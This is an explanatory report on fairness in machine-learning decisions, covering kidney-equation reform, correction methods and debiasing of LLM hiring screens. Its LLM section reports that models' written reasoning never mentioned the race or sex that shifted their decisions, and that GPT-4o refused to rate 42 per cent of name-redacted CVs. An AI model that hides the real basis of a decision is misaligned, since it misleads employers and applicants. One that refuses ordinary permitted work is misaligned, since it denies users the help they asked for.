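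Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. A third of the benefit of better data came from its effect on engineers, who worked longer and responded more to financial incentives when they had it.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic. Suppose two engineers predict the score of a woman who will get 250 points. Without the reminder they predict 200 and 280, and with it they predict 230 and 250. The predictions with the reminder are much closer to her score, but the average is 240 both times, so the engineers still underestimate her by 10 points on average.

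Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced the bias in their models, but most did not follow it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and colleagues' workshop paper gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

The experiment shows that advice can change a model but often doesn't. It cannot show whether a recruiter or teacher would have improved on the paper's advice. It does suggest that domain experts could usefully find out who is missing from the data before an engineer starts work. A loan officer, for example, could point out that the lender used to refuse most minority applicants.

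Cowgill and colleagues also tested whether the engineers' backgrounds mattered. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. But programs by two men tended to make the same errors, so combining a man's program with a woman's improved the predictions more than combining two men's. If two models have errors of typical size s, and r is the correlation between those errors, the typical error of their average is

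s × √[(1 + r)/2].

If two estimates each have a typical error of 10, averaging them reduces the error to 7.1 when their errors are unrelated, but only to 9.5 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The same applies to a panel of experts estimating a risk. Five clinicians who trained together may share most of their mistakes, in which case averaging their answers will remove little of the error.

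### Choosing a target by its score

Software can now train a model on a proposed target within seconds and show how well the model predicts it. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) tested how this affects people's choice of target. In the study, 48 students who knew some machine learning chose targets for two models, one to identify students whose grades had suffered in the COVID-19 pandemic and one to identify students whose mental health had suffered. The data came from a student survey that recorded neither outcome directly. For each model, participants could pick one of ten survey answers or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets. The researchers selected the answers so that participants had to trade off how well a target fit the model's goal against how well it could be predicted.

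Each student used two of four versions of the software. All four showed the share of affected students that a model identified (its sensitivity). One version made no recommendations, one recommended the targets that were easiest to predict, one recommended those closest to the goal, and one combined the two criteria. The last two also displayed a score for how well each target fitted the goal.

Students who did not see this score chose targets that were easier to predict but fitted worse. Compared with the version that combined both criteria, the version without recommendations led to targets with 1.16 standard deviations lower fit and 0.84 higher sensitivity, both large effects. Students without recommendations typically began with targets that fitted well, then drifted towards ones that were easier to predict. They did not seem to notice, because students in every condition described their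 final choice as moderately relevant. The researchers had a language model calculate fit from the wording of each target, but they found the same pattern using the students' own judgements.

Guo and colleagues think that rapid feedback encouraged the drift. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because all four versions gave rapid feedback. It provides better evidence for displaying a target's fit next to its accuracy as a remedy. Guo and colleagues add that professionals might be less easily swayed than students, because professionals have a clearer idea of what makes a model useful.

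The experiment measured whether a target suited its purpose, not whether it treated groups equally. But the two can be connected, as they were in the health-risk score.

### Warnings, and criteria from the public

Fairness warnings can also influence which features people choose. Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, gave US adults recruited online ten minutes to build the best model of mortgage approvals they could from 10,000 real applications. Half the participants saw only measures of accuracy. The other half also saw a warning whenever they selected race, gender or ethnicity, and a chart of the model's true positive rate for each group (the share of applicants approved by the lender whom the model would also approve).

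The researchers excluded 14 people for failing attention checks or not following instructions, leaving 34 in the analysis. Participants who saw the warning and chart used an average of 1.1 of the three sensitive features, compared with 2.4 for the other participants. The largest gap between groups in true positive rates averaged 4.7 percentage points in models built by those who saw the warning and chart, and 14.2 points in the other participants' models.

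This is a substantial improvement on the chosen measure, but the labels were lenders' past decisions. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from creditworthy people in each of two groups, and approves 90 from the majority and 50 from the minority. Against those labels, a model that copies every decision has a true positive rate of 100 per cent for both groups. The measured gap is zero, even though the model refuses five times as many creditworthy minority applicants as majority ones. The warning also encourages people to delete race and gender, which leaves any proxies for them in place.

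Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 members of the public with no training in AI to write the fairness criteria themselves. In sessions of about 95 minutes, the participants examined a credit model trained on a well-known set of 1,000 German loan records and used a prototype tool to turn their ideas into 47 measurable criteria.

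Many of these criteria differed from what an auditor would normally test. Of the 15 that applied a standard measure to a feature, only two concerned age or gender. One participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of a good rating as other people with good credit. Another 18 criteria concerned how the model reaches its decisions, for instance that credit history should count more than anything else. Ten of those 18 excluded certain features from the model.

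The participants also disagreed with each other. Some wanted to remove gender from the model, while others were content to keep it as long as it did not affect the result. An organisation that asks the public for criteria therefore has to choose between them, and some popular criteria, such as leaving gender out, may not achieve what people hope. Luo and colleagues used the criteria to assess the credit model but did not change it, so their work shows what people ask for but does not test what would happen if a lender followed their criteria.

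### Race in the kidney equation

None of these studies tracked what happened after a model was put into use. Kidney medicine is a rare case where experts changed a formula and researchers then counted what patients received.

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The result, called *eGFR*, falls as the kidneys fail. American patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR is 20 or lower, or once they begin dialysis. Two widely used equations multiplied the result for Black patients by 1.159 or 1.210, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). If a white patient's result was 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level got 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 and did not qualify. His unadjusted result had to fall to 20/1.159 = 17.3 first. If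 his kidney function was falling by 3 points a year, this delayed him by about 11 months.

In 2020, two American kidney organisations set up a task force to review the use of race. It recommended a new equation without race in September 2021. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, required race-neutral calculations for new listings in July 2022. As *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains, the new rule did not help Black patients who were already on the list and had joined it too late.

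According to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, a second rule took effect on 5 January 2023. Hospitals had to search for patients' old test results that were above 20 with the race-based equation but would have been 20 or lower without it. The patient's waiting time then counted from the date of that test.

The new equation had little visible effect on the waiting list at first. OPTN counted 6,629 new listings of Black candidates in the six months after the first rule took effect, compared with 6,605 before it. One likely reason is that many patients learn of their kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, and they then qualify through dialysis regardless of the equation's result. Late referral to specialists was a main complaint about the old equation, but nobody appears to have published a count of referrals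 before and after the change.

The second rule had clearer effects. According to HCPLive, Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues analysed the records of 181,314 transplant candidates between January 2022 and June 2025. Hospitals corrected the waiting times of 21,119 people, who gained a median of 1.7 years. The researchers compared the level and trend of transplants before and after the rule took effect, and found that the rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 people with corrected waiting times received a kidney during the study, although many of them would have received one anyway. White patients still had the highest transplant rate.

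After the initial rise, the rate for Black candidates fell by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings each month. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the kidney specialist Pranav Garimella says the rate levelled off because the policy has now given Black candidates what they were historically owed. But the rate fell just as fast among all other candidates, so the decline does not show that Black candidates were losing what they had gained.

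It is less clear whether other candidates lost out. Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving one patient up the list moves others down unless the supply grows. The supply did grow, and the United States carried out a record 28,142 kidney transplants in 2023, according to the *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* (2025). The study found no significant change for other candidates, but its confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.8 transplants per 1,000 listings to a gain of 0.7. Because other candidates made up 69 per cent of the total, a loss of 1.8 per 1,000 would offset about three quarters of the Black candidates' gain.

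The rule also missed many people it was meant to help. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) describes a separate study by Jesse Schold, who found that hospitals corrected 32 per cent of Black candidates' listings, with large differences between hospitals. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that, of 274 eligible patients at one hospital, 109 got waiting time back, while 104 lacked the old laboratory results they needed. Patients who had seen doctors regularly were more likely to have these results, so the correction probably did least for those with the poorest access to care.

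### Did removing race make the equation better?

Experts still disagree about the new equation. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* compares both equations with direct measurements of kidney function. With the 2009 race-based equation, a result of 75 meant practically the same measured function in Black and non-Black people. With the 2021 equation, the same result means very different levels of function in the two groups, so only the old equation was calibrated by race. The paper also criticizes the task force for urging immediate adoption before anyone could debate its decision.

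*Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* reports the opposite, that the new equation was more accurate for both Black and white patients. It also cites an estimate from US survey data that switching to the new equation would increase diagnoses of chronic kidney disease by 11 per cent among Black adults and reduce them by 20 per cent among everyone else. If many of those who lose a diagnosis are ill, some will get treatment later than they should. The change therefore removes some errors and moves others from one group to another, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how harmful each error is.

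A change that is right for one formula may be wrong for another, as the COMPAS scores showed for sex. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* describes how a staff team at University Hospital at Downstate in New York reviewed several clinical formulas that used race. The team decided to change the kidney equation but not the lung-function tests, because it first wanted more data on the alternatives. This is a good use of clinical experts, who can judge each formula by what doctors do with the result.

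### When the experts are the source of the bias

Experts also put race into the kidney equation in the first place. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, researchers added the adjustment in 1999 based on a false theory about creatinine and studies with few Black participants. Clinicians used it for two decades.

More often, experts pass on their biases through the labels, as at St George's and possibly in the mortgage data that Li and Toxtli-Hernández used. In an earlier version of their paper, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2025) describe a car finance project whose team first planned to predict whether a dealer would approve a borrower. The team could not get all the dealers' decisions, so it predicted credit scores instead, because an analyst knew that dealers relied on them. The analyst was right, but this knowledge helped the team imitate dealers rather than predict who would repay.

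Asking several experts to relabel the records does not remove bias if they share a prejudice. If five loan officers all distrust seasonal workers, they will agree and still be wrong. The lender could check their labels against whether a random sample of loans was eventually repaid, but only for applicants who received a loan.

The modeller's questions therefore matter. The loan officer may be a poor judge of which minority applicants deserve a loan, but she may still know that clerks phone only some customers before the deadline. She can help the modeller remove other people's bias if he asks how the records came about, but asking her whom she would approve can add her own bias to the model.

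### What a better test would look like

There is good evidence that developers often work without domain experts, and some experimental evidence that advice, warnings and relevance scores change the models people build. There is very little evidence that involving experts reduces bias in decisions. The kidney case comes closest, but the measured gain followed an order to correct individual records, and there is no comparison with a country or hospital system that had the same problem but no task force.

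A randomised trial could test whether involving experts makes models less biased. A welfare agency building fraud models for 30 offices could randomly choose 15 offices where caseworkers would help build the model, and leave the other 15 models to its developers. A year later, it could investigate a random sample of claims in every office and compare how often the models had led to investigations of honest claimants in each group.

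## How do the technical corrections work?

A model may still treat groups unequally after experts have helped choose its target and features. The modeller can then change the training data, the training procedure or the rule that turns scores into decisions. Most corrections equalise one measure across groups, so the modeller first has to choose which one.

### Before training: reweighing the records

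*Reweighing* gives some past records more influence than others, so that group membership and the label are unrelated in the weighted data. Each record gets the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it.

Suppose an employer has records of 100 past applicants. Managers rated 36 of the 60 people in group A suitable, but only 12 of the 40 people in group B.

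| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, suitable | 36 | 0.60 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Group A, unsuitable | 24 | 0.60 × 0.52 / 0.24 = 1.3 | 31.2 |
| Group B, suitable | 12 | 0.40 × 0.48 / 0.12 = 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Group B, unsuitable | 28 | 0.40 × 0.52 / 0.28 = 0.74 | 20.8 |

Before weighting, 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B were rated suitable. After weighting, the share is 48 per cent in both groups (28.8 of 60 and 19.2 of 40). During training, a mistake about a suitable person from group B counts twice as much as one about a suitable person from group A.

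Reweighing would eliminate the false gap in the two-postcode town, where clerks' selective phone calls had made minority borrowers look twice as likely to pay late. Late minority borrowers would get a weight of 0.75 and late majority borrowers a weight of 1.5. The weighted share of late payers would then be 15 per cent in both postcodes, and the data would give the model no basis for favouring applicants from the North. But the formula would give the same weights if minority borrowers really had paid late twice as often, and the model would then underestimate their risk and overestimate that of majority borrowers.

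Equal labels also don't guarantee equal decisions. Suppose these are the weighted records of another lender, whose model uses only income:

| | Group A repaid | Group B repaid | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 44 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 60 of 100 |
| Low income | 6 of 20 | 34 of 80 | 40 of 100 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

If the lender approves anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying, it approves everyone with a high income and nobody else. It therefore approves 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, even though their weighted repayment rates are equal. When Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) compared several corrections on real data in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, reweighing also often left a substantial gap.

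### During training: a limit on the gap

Agarwal and colleagues' own method puts the limit into the training itself. The modeller chooses the largest acceptable gap, ε, and the program looks for the model h that makes the fewest errors while meeting the condition

|P(h approves | group) − P(h approves)| ≤ ε for every group.

Ordinary training software cannot handle such a condition directly, but it can take a separate penalty for each possible mistake, so the method turns the condition into penalties. It first trains an ordinary model and measures the gap. If the model approves group A too often, the program slightly raises the penalty for every approval in group A and lowers it for every approval in group B. It then trains a new model with these penalties, measures the gap again and adjusts the penalties, repeating this until neither the penalties nor the model needs to change much.

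For example, suppose 60 per cent of applicants belong to group A and 40 per cent to group B, and that any wrong decision has a cost of 1. If the program sets λ, the penalty on the excess, at 0.1, then approving an applicant adds 0.1/0.6 − 0.1 = 0.067 to the expected cost in group A and subtracts 0.1 in group B. Before this adjustment, approving someone with a chance q of repaying has an expected cost of 1 − q, and refusing them has an expected cost of q. After it, approval has the lower expected cost when q is above 53 per cent in group A and above 45 per cent in group B. A model can apply these two thresholds exactly if group membership is one of its inputs; otherwise it can only approximate them, by relying more on features that favour group B.

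The method needs to know each person's group during training but not when the model is in use. It also works with other measures, such as equal error rates, but not with calibration or equal precision. The limit applies to each group's distance from the overall rate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard descriptions of corrections, points out that the gap between two groups can therefore be up to twice the limit. With a limit of 5 points, one group can be 5 points above the overall rate and another 5 points below it. The gap may be even larger for new applicants, especially if the training data contain few people from one group.

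The result is usually a mixture of several models, and the software picks one at random for each applicant. Two people with identical files can therefore get different answers, which would be hard to explain to the one who was refused. A lender that wants a single model can instead try a range of penalties and choose one of the resulting models. This is practical for two groups, but the number of combinations grows quickly as groups are added.

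*Adversarial training* uses a second model as an opponent. The first model predicts the target, and the second tries to guess each person's group from that prediction. The program trains the first model to minimise

prediction error − α × the opponent's error,

so it gains by making the opponent fail. The modeller sets α to decide how much accuracy to give up. If the opponent can do no better than chance, the predictions contain no information about group membership, and selection rates are equal. If the opponent also sees the true outcome, the procedure pushes towards equal error rates instead.

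### After training: separate thresholds

A lender that buys a finished score cannot retrain the model behind it but can change the threshold for approving a loan. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to choose a threshold for each group so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. The paper calls this *equal opportunity*.

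The invented lender in the earlier example gains $100 when a loan is repaid and loses $500 when the borrower defaults, so lending is profitable on average only when the chance of repayment is above about 83 per cent.

| Chance of repaying | Group A applicants | Of whom would repay | Group B applicants | Of whom would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 100 | 90 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 150 | 120 |
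| 50% | 40 | 20 | 140 | 70 |
| Total | 290 | 240 | 390 | 280 |

With a threshold of 83 per cent for both groups, the lender approves 180 of the 240 people in group A who would repay (75 per cent), but only 90 of the 280 in group B (32 per cent). If it lowers the threshold for group B to 80 per cent, it approves 210 of the 280, which is also 75 per cent. The 150 extra loans lose $20 each on average, so the lender's expected profit falls from $12,000 to $9,000.

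Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would lose by applying the corrections. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82 per cent of borrowers do not default. It would keep 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit with the same threshold for everyone, 92.8 per cent with equal opportunity and 69.8 per cent with equal approval rates. These figures illustrate the method but do not predict a real lender's losses, because the researchers counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan.

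Equalising the false positive rates as well leaves 80.2 per cent of the profit. The scores were less accurate for minority groups, so no pair of thresholds could make both error rates match. The lender would have to approve some borderline applicants at random, and judge everyone as poorly as it judges the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the lender now bears the cost of poor predictions and, unlike the applicants, can improve them, for instance by collecting better data.

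This method faces a serious legal objection. In the example, the lender refuses someone from group A with an 80 per cent chance of repaying and approves someone from group B with the same chance. If the groups are races or sexes, that is disparate treatment, and good intentions are not a general defence. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Hardt and colleagues write that their method can amount to a kind of affirmative action.

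Corrections during training don't openly apply a different rule to each group, but they may still face the objection. The 2026 credit regulation still covers neutral criteria designed to help or harm a group, and a rejected majority applicant could argue that a model trained to close a racial gap uses such criteria.

Adjusting thresholds also can't separate different causes of a disparity. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical statistics for score, group and outcome. In one, the score relies on a feature such as the language spoken at home, which only indicates a person's group. In the other, it relies on wealth, which directly affects whether people repay. The correction changes the thresholds by the same amount in both cases, although a loan officer might object only to the first score.

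### Across subgroups: multicalibration

A score can be calibrated for women and men, and for younger and older people, but still be wrong for younger women. Suppose 400 applicants, 100 each of younger women, older women, younger men and older men, all receive a default risk of 20 per cent. If 30 younger women, 10 older women, 10 younger men and 30 older men default, the default rate is 20 per cent for women, men, younger people and older people. But it is 30 per cent for younger women, so the score understates their risk.

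| | Applicants | Defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Older women | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Younger men | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Older men | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The default rate is 20 per cent among women, men, younger people and older people, so checking sex and age separately reveals nothing wrong. But a lender with a 15 per cent threshold would refuse 200 people whose real risk is 10 per cent.

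*Multicalibration* requires the score to be right on average in every subgroup on a long list, and at every score level:

|average outcome − average score| ≤ α for each subgroup and score level.

The program checks each subgroup combination that contains enough people, and the subgroups may overlap. When the average score in a combination is off by more than α, the program shifts everyone's score in it by the amount needed to correct the average, then starts checking again. In the example, it would raise the scores of younger women and older men to 30 per cent and lower the others to 10 per cent.

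The process always ends, because every shift reduces the average squared error by d² times the share of people affected. If α is 0.1 and the program ignores combinations that contain fewer than 5 per cent of people, each shift reduces the error by at least 0.0005. The error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most 2,000 shifts.

Unlike the other corrections, this one doesn't trade accuracy for equality on the data the program uses. But it doesn't equalise selection rates or error rates. It also needs reliable outcome data for every subgroup, which small subgroups often lack.

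### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender may not need a special algorithm if it can find another ordinary model that is just as accurate and has a smaller gap between groups. Such models can exist because two models with the same overall accuracy can make mistakes about different people.

Suppose 500 majority and 500 minority applicants ask for a loan, and 400 in each group would repay. Two models each refuse everyone who would default and wrongly refuse 100 people who would repay, so both are 90 per cent accurate. The first wrongly refuses 10 majority and 90 minority applicants, so it approves 78 per cent of the majority and 62 per cent of the minority, an impact ratio of 0.79. The second wrongly refuses 50 from each group and approves 70 per cent of both. Equally accurate models can differ in this way on real data because many features overlap. For example, years at the same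 address and years in the same job may both indicate a steady life, and a model can rely on either.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) concludes that there will often be many equally accurate ways to select people, with different effects on each group. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) goes further, arguing that a less discriminatory alternative exists in nearly all cases where a model has a disparate impact. That is probably too strong as a general rule. A bank that uses 500 features has many models to choose from, but a lender that scores people only on income and existing debts may find no useful alternative.

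The lender starts with the model it would otherwise use and decides how much accuracy it is willing to lose, which may be none. It then trains many variants. Some leave out a feature or replace it with a similar one, some use different training settings, and some include a penalty for the gap between groups. The lender measures each variant's accuracy and impact ratio on records it did not use for training, discards any variant that another beats on both measures, and chooses from the rest. A lender that looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find the fairest variant. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites work by Sokol and colleagues arguing that choosing on accuracy alone leads to much less fair results, and that developers should explicitly consider fairness when they choose.

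A long search can appear to reduce the gap when it hasn't. Suppose 200 variants all have a true gap of 10 points, and the measured gap is typically off by 2 points because of chance. If the errors are unrelated, the variant with the smallest measured gap will show about 4.5 points, even though it is no better than the others. The lender therefore needs to check the chosen variant on new records, as it would after searching through many subgroups.

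The alternative model may also refuse different people. Among applicants who would repay, the second model in the example approves 40 more from the minority and 40 fewer from the majority. This may well be fairer, but an applicant could reasonably ask why her loan depended on a choice between two equally good models.

Whether anyone searches for a less discriminatory model depends on the law. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* points out that plaintiffs have rarely been able to find out whether an alternative exists, while companies have had little reason to look for one. By 2024, several federal and state regulators had told firms to search while developing their models. The federal retreat from disparate impact weakens firms' incentive to search. The Justice Department's opinion on employment would require claimants to name an alternative themselves, which they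 can hardly do without the employer's data.

### Language models: instructions against bias

Employers who screen CVs with a large language model often cannot retrain it. The easiest correction is to add an instruction to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. The gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero in a simple test, but returned when the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture. In the model Mistral Small, the gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points.

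Small changes to the task had large effects on bias. Three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no for a job at Meta. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but returned when the employer wanted only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The written reasoning did not help to detect the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which one model changed its decision depending on the candidate's apparent race or sex, and the model's explanations never mentioned either.

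*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in Japanese. Five models rated 60 CVs from 1 to 10, with each CV shown under 12 male and 12 female names. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. When the researchers instructed the models to disregard name and gender, the difference was still 0.14 points, and the reduction was not statistically significant. They tried only one wording of the instruction, so another might work better.

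Removing the names eliminated almost the whole difference. This was almost inevitable because the male and female versions differed only in the name, so any remaining difference could only be noise. Real CVs contain other clues, such as the languages in the Singapore experiment by Tan and colleagues. Removing names can also cause practical problems. GPT-4o refused to rate 42 per cent of the CVs in which Hoffstedde and colleagues had replaced the name with a placeholder.

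### Language models: editing what the model represents

An organisation with access to a model's internals can intervene there instead. When a language model reads a CV, each layer turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A characteristic such as race or sex often corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers, so that, for example, the activations for white-sounding names lie further along the race direction than those for Black-sounding names.

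Karvonen and Marks located the race direction by running the model on invented texts about Black and white people and averaging the activations for each. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives the direction u. They then calculated the midpoint b between the groups along this direction. When the model reads a real CV, the edit changes each set of activations v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

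where v·u is the position of v along the direction. If the average position is 6 for white candidates and 2 for Black candidates, the midpoint is 4, and the edit moves every candidate to 4. It leaves all other directions alone. The researchers did the same for sex, in every layer of the model.

In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all. It also reduced gaps that arose when CVs mentioned a historically Black university, although the researchers had found the direction from other texts. On a standard test of general knowledge, three of the models lost about 1 point or less and the fourth lost 3.7. The gaps had favoured Black and female candidates, so the edit reduced an advantage for the groups that corrections usually aim to help.

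Other studies suggest that the edit doesn't always carry over so well. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) used a different method to locate race inside two smaller models. The researchers' edit for university admissions also worked for hiring, but it could fail when they reworded the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race outright. Karvonen and Marks report that this edit removed about half the bias. An employer would therefore have to test the edit on its own prompts.

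More recent work confirms that editing a model can work better than instructing it, at least outside hiring. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), editing a demographic direction changed a model's recommendations up to 9.2 times as much as telling it to ignore demographics, and the instruction sometimes made another model worse. But the edit in this comparison was five times as strong as needed to delete the direction. An edit that strong reverses the demographic signal and makes it four times as large, which could create a new bias in a hiring model.

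A model can also pass an output test while retaining the information that would make it biased. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that models treated mortgage applicants with Black and white names equally, but that amplifying the models' internal race signal could reverse nearly all decisions of certain kinds.

Most employers rent a closed model that they cannot edit, so they depend on its provider to correct bias. Providers change how their models treat groups. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's small model from 2024 favoured Black candidates, unlike its 2023 model. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or sex. Outsiders cannot tell from these results which change in training was responsible.

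### What the large comparisons find

In an early test on four datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found in 2018 that almost every correction they tried could shrink the gap substantially with little loss of accuracy. Researchers have since run larger comparisons that also cover who gains and who loses.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight corrections, including reweighing and adversarial training, to 44 prediction tasks about income, credit, reoffending, bank deposits and health care. Depending on the correction, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose by a statistically large amount in 37.5 to 84.4 per cent of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell by a large amount in 31.3 to 62.5 per cent. Among people who deserved the favourable decision, the corrections also gave it to more of the disadvantaged group and fewer of the advantaged group. The more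 a correction narrowed the gap between the groups, the larger both changes tended to be.

This is still better than in image recognition, where earlier researchers found that corrections often narrowed the gap by making the model worse for everyone. But the ranges are wide, so a modeller cannot assume a correction will work on a new dataset. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that correcting a model for one characteristic can widen the gap for another, so a lender that corrects for sex should check the gap for race again afterwards.

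Language models have not replaced the older methods. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventional corrections with eight that give a language model a few carefully chosen examples and let it make the prediction. On average, the conventional methods left gaps 48 to 60 per cent smaller, depending on the measure, and were 11 per cent more accurate. If the language model left a gap of 10 points, a conventional correction would typically leave 4 or 5. The researchers mainly used GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, but report that stronger models did not change the result. Training a language model on all the records helped considerably, but the gaps were still not significantly smaller than with the conventional methods.

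Earlier studies reported better results for language models because their test sets had equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Li and colleagues found that the same methods looked 36 to 138 per cent fairer on such test sets than on realistic ones.

A well-tuned model without any correction often did as well as the specialised methods in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which compared corrections on seven datasets, mainly for models that interpret images. No correction was best on every dataset. Randomly altering the training images, a common technique not designed to reduce bias, improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets. Methods that penalise the gap during training had the clearest losses in accuracy. Loan and welfare records differ from images, so the ranking may not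 carry over, but a modeller should at least compare any correction with a well-tuned ordinary model.

To help one group without hurting the other, Chen and colleagues also tried applying the best correction only to the disadvantaged group and leaving everyone else's predictions unchanged. The disadvantaged group kept its gains, the advantaged group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they corrected everyone's predictions. However, this again means using a different rule for each group, with the same legal risk as separate thresholds. It also means accepting, on average, about one more person in every hundred. A lender may be able to make the extra loans, but an employer with ten vacancies can't make extra hires.

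## Why can a corrected model pass its tests and still be biased?

Modellers test a correction on past records, which may contain the same discrimination as the training data, leave out the people an organisation turned away, or come from a different population. A correction can also narrow the gap between groups without improving how anyone is treated.

### Biased labels in the test data

A model that copies managers who discriminated looks accurate when their past decisions also serve as the test labels. An older applicant who deserved an interview but didn't get one is labeled as someone the model should reject.

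*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with data from an earlier experiment on employers. Neumark, Burn and Button had sent 40,208 invented CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities, for sales staff, administrative assistants, janitors and security guards. The CVs showed comparable skills and experience, but the researchers randomly set each applicant's age at about 30, 50 or 65. Employers called back the middle group 18 per cent less often than the youngest, and the oldest group 35 per cent less often than the youngest.

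In an ordinary applicant pool, older and younger people differ in many ways, so nobody knows what the callback rates would be without discrimination. Here, ages were assigned to the CVs at random, so the age groups are equally qualified on average and should get callbacks at the same rate. But 19 per cent of the younger applicants got one, compared with 14 per cent of the older ones. This difference shows roughly how many labels are wrong, but not which ones.

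To estimate which ones, Sariola and colleagues trained a model to predict callbacks and asked it for each CV's chance at a younger and at an older age. If a CV has a 30 per cent chance with the younger age and 12 per cent with the older, the estimated effect of age is 18 points. The researchers then turned younger applicants' callbacks into rejections and older applicants' rejections into callbacks, one pair at a time, until the rates were equal. They wanted to change the labels for which age had been decisive. (The published procedure picks the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect, which contradicts this aim and may be a misprint.)

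Next they trained models to imitate the employers and used each model to select the top 16 per cent of applicants. To test a correction, they randomly deleted rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate, which serves the same purpose as reweighing. The table gives results for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The gap is the false positive rate of younger applicants minus that of older ones, so a positive number means the model favours the young.

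| Training data | Labels in the test | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Original | 3.8 |
| Equal callback rates | Original | −3.1 |
| Equal callback rates | Repaired | 4.2 |
| Repaired labels | Repaired | 1.7 |

The correction seemed to have removed the bias against older applicants, and even reversed it slightly, when measured against the employers' own decisions, but the bias was still there when measured against the repaired labels. The remaining gap was larger in a neural network, at 9.5 points, than in the random forest. Training the random forest on repaired labels cut its gap from 4.2 to 1.7 points, but the model also ranked applicants slightly less accurately.

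The original labels were even more misleading when the applicant pool was skewed. Employers preferred applicants who spoke Spanish, which was unrelated to age in the experiment. The researchers deleted CVs until 90 per cent of the younger applicants and 10 per cent of the older ones spoke it, an imbalance that could occur in a real pool. On the original labels, the corrected neural network then appeared to disadvantage younger applicants by 11 points, but on the repaired labels it disadvantaged older applicants by 27.

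The repaired labels are only estimates, because nobody knows which applicants deserved a callback. The researchers repaired the training and test labels with the same procedure, so the 60 per cent improvement partly measures how consistent that procedure is. The models were poor predictors. Given one applicant who got a callback and one who didn't, they ranked the first higher only 58 or 59 per cent of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Sariola and colleagues list age group among the models' inputs, but many employers would leave it out. The study covers one dataset, one characteristic and one simple correction.

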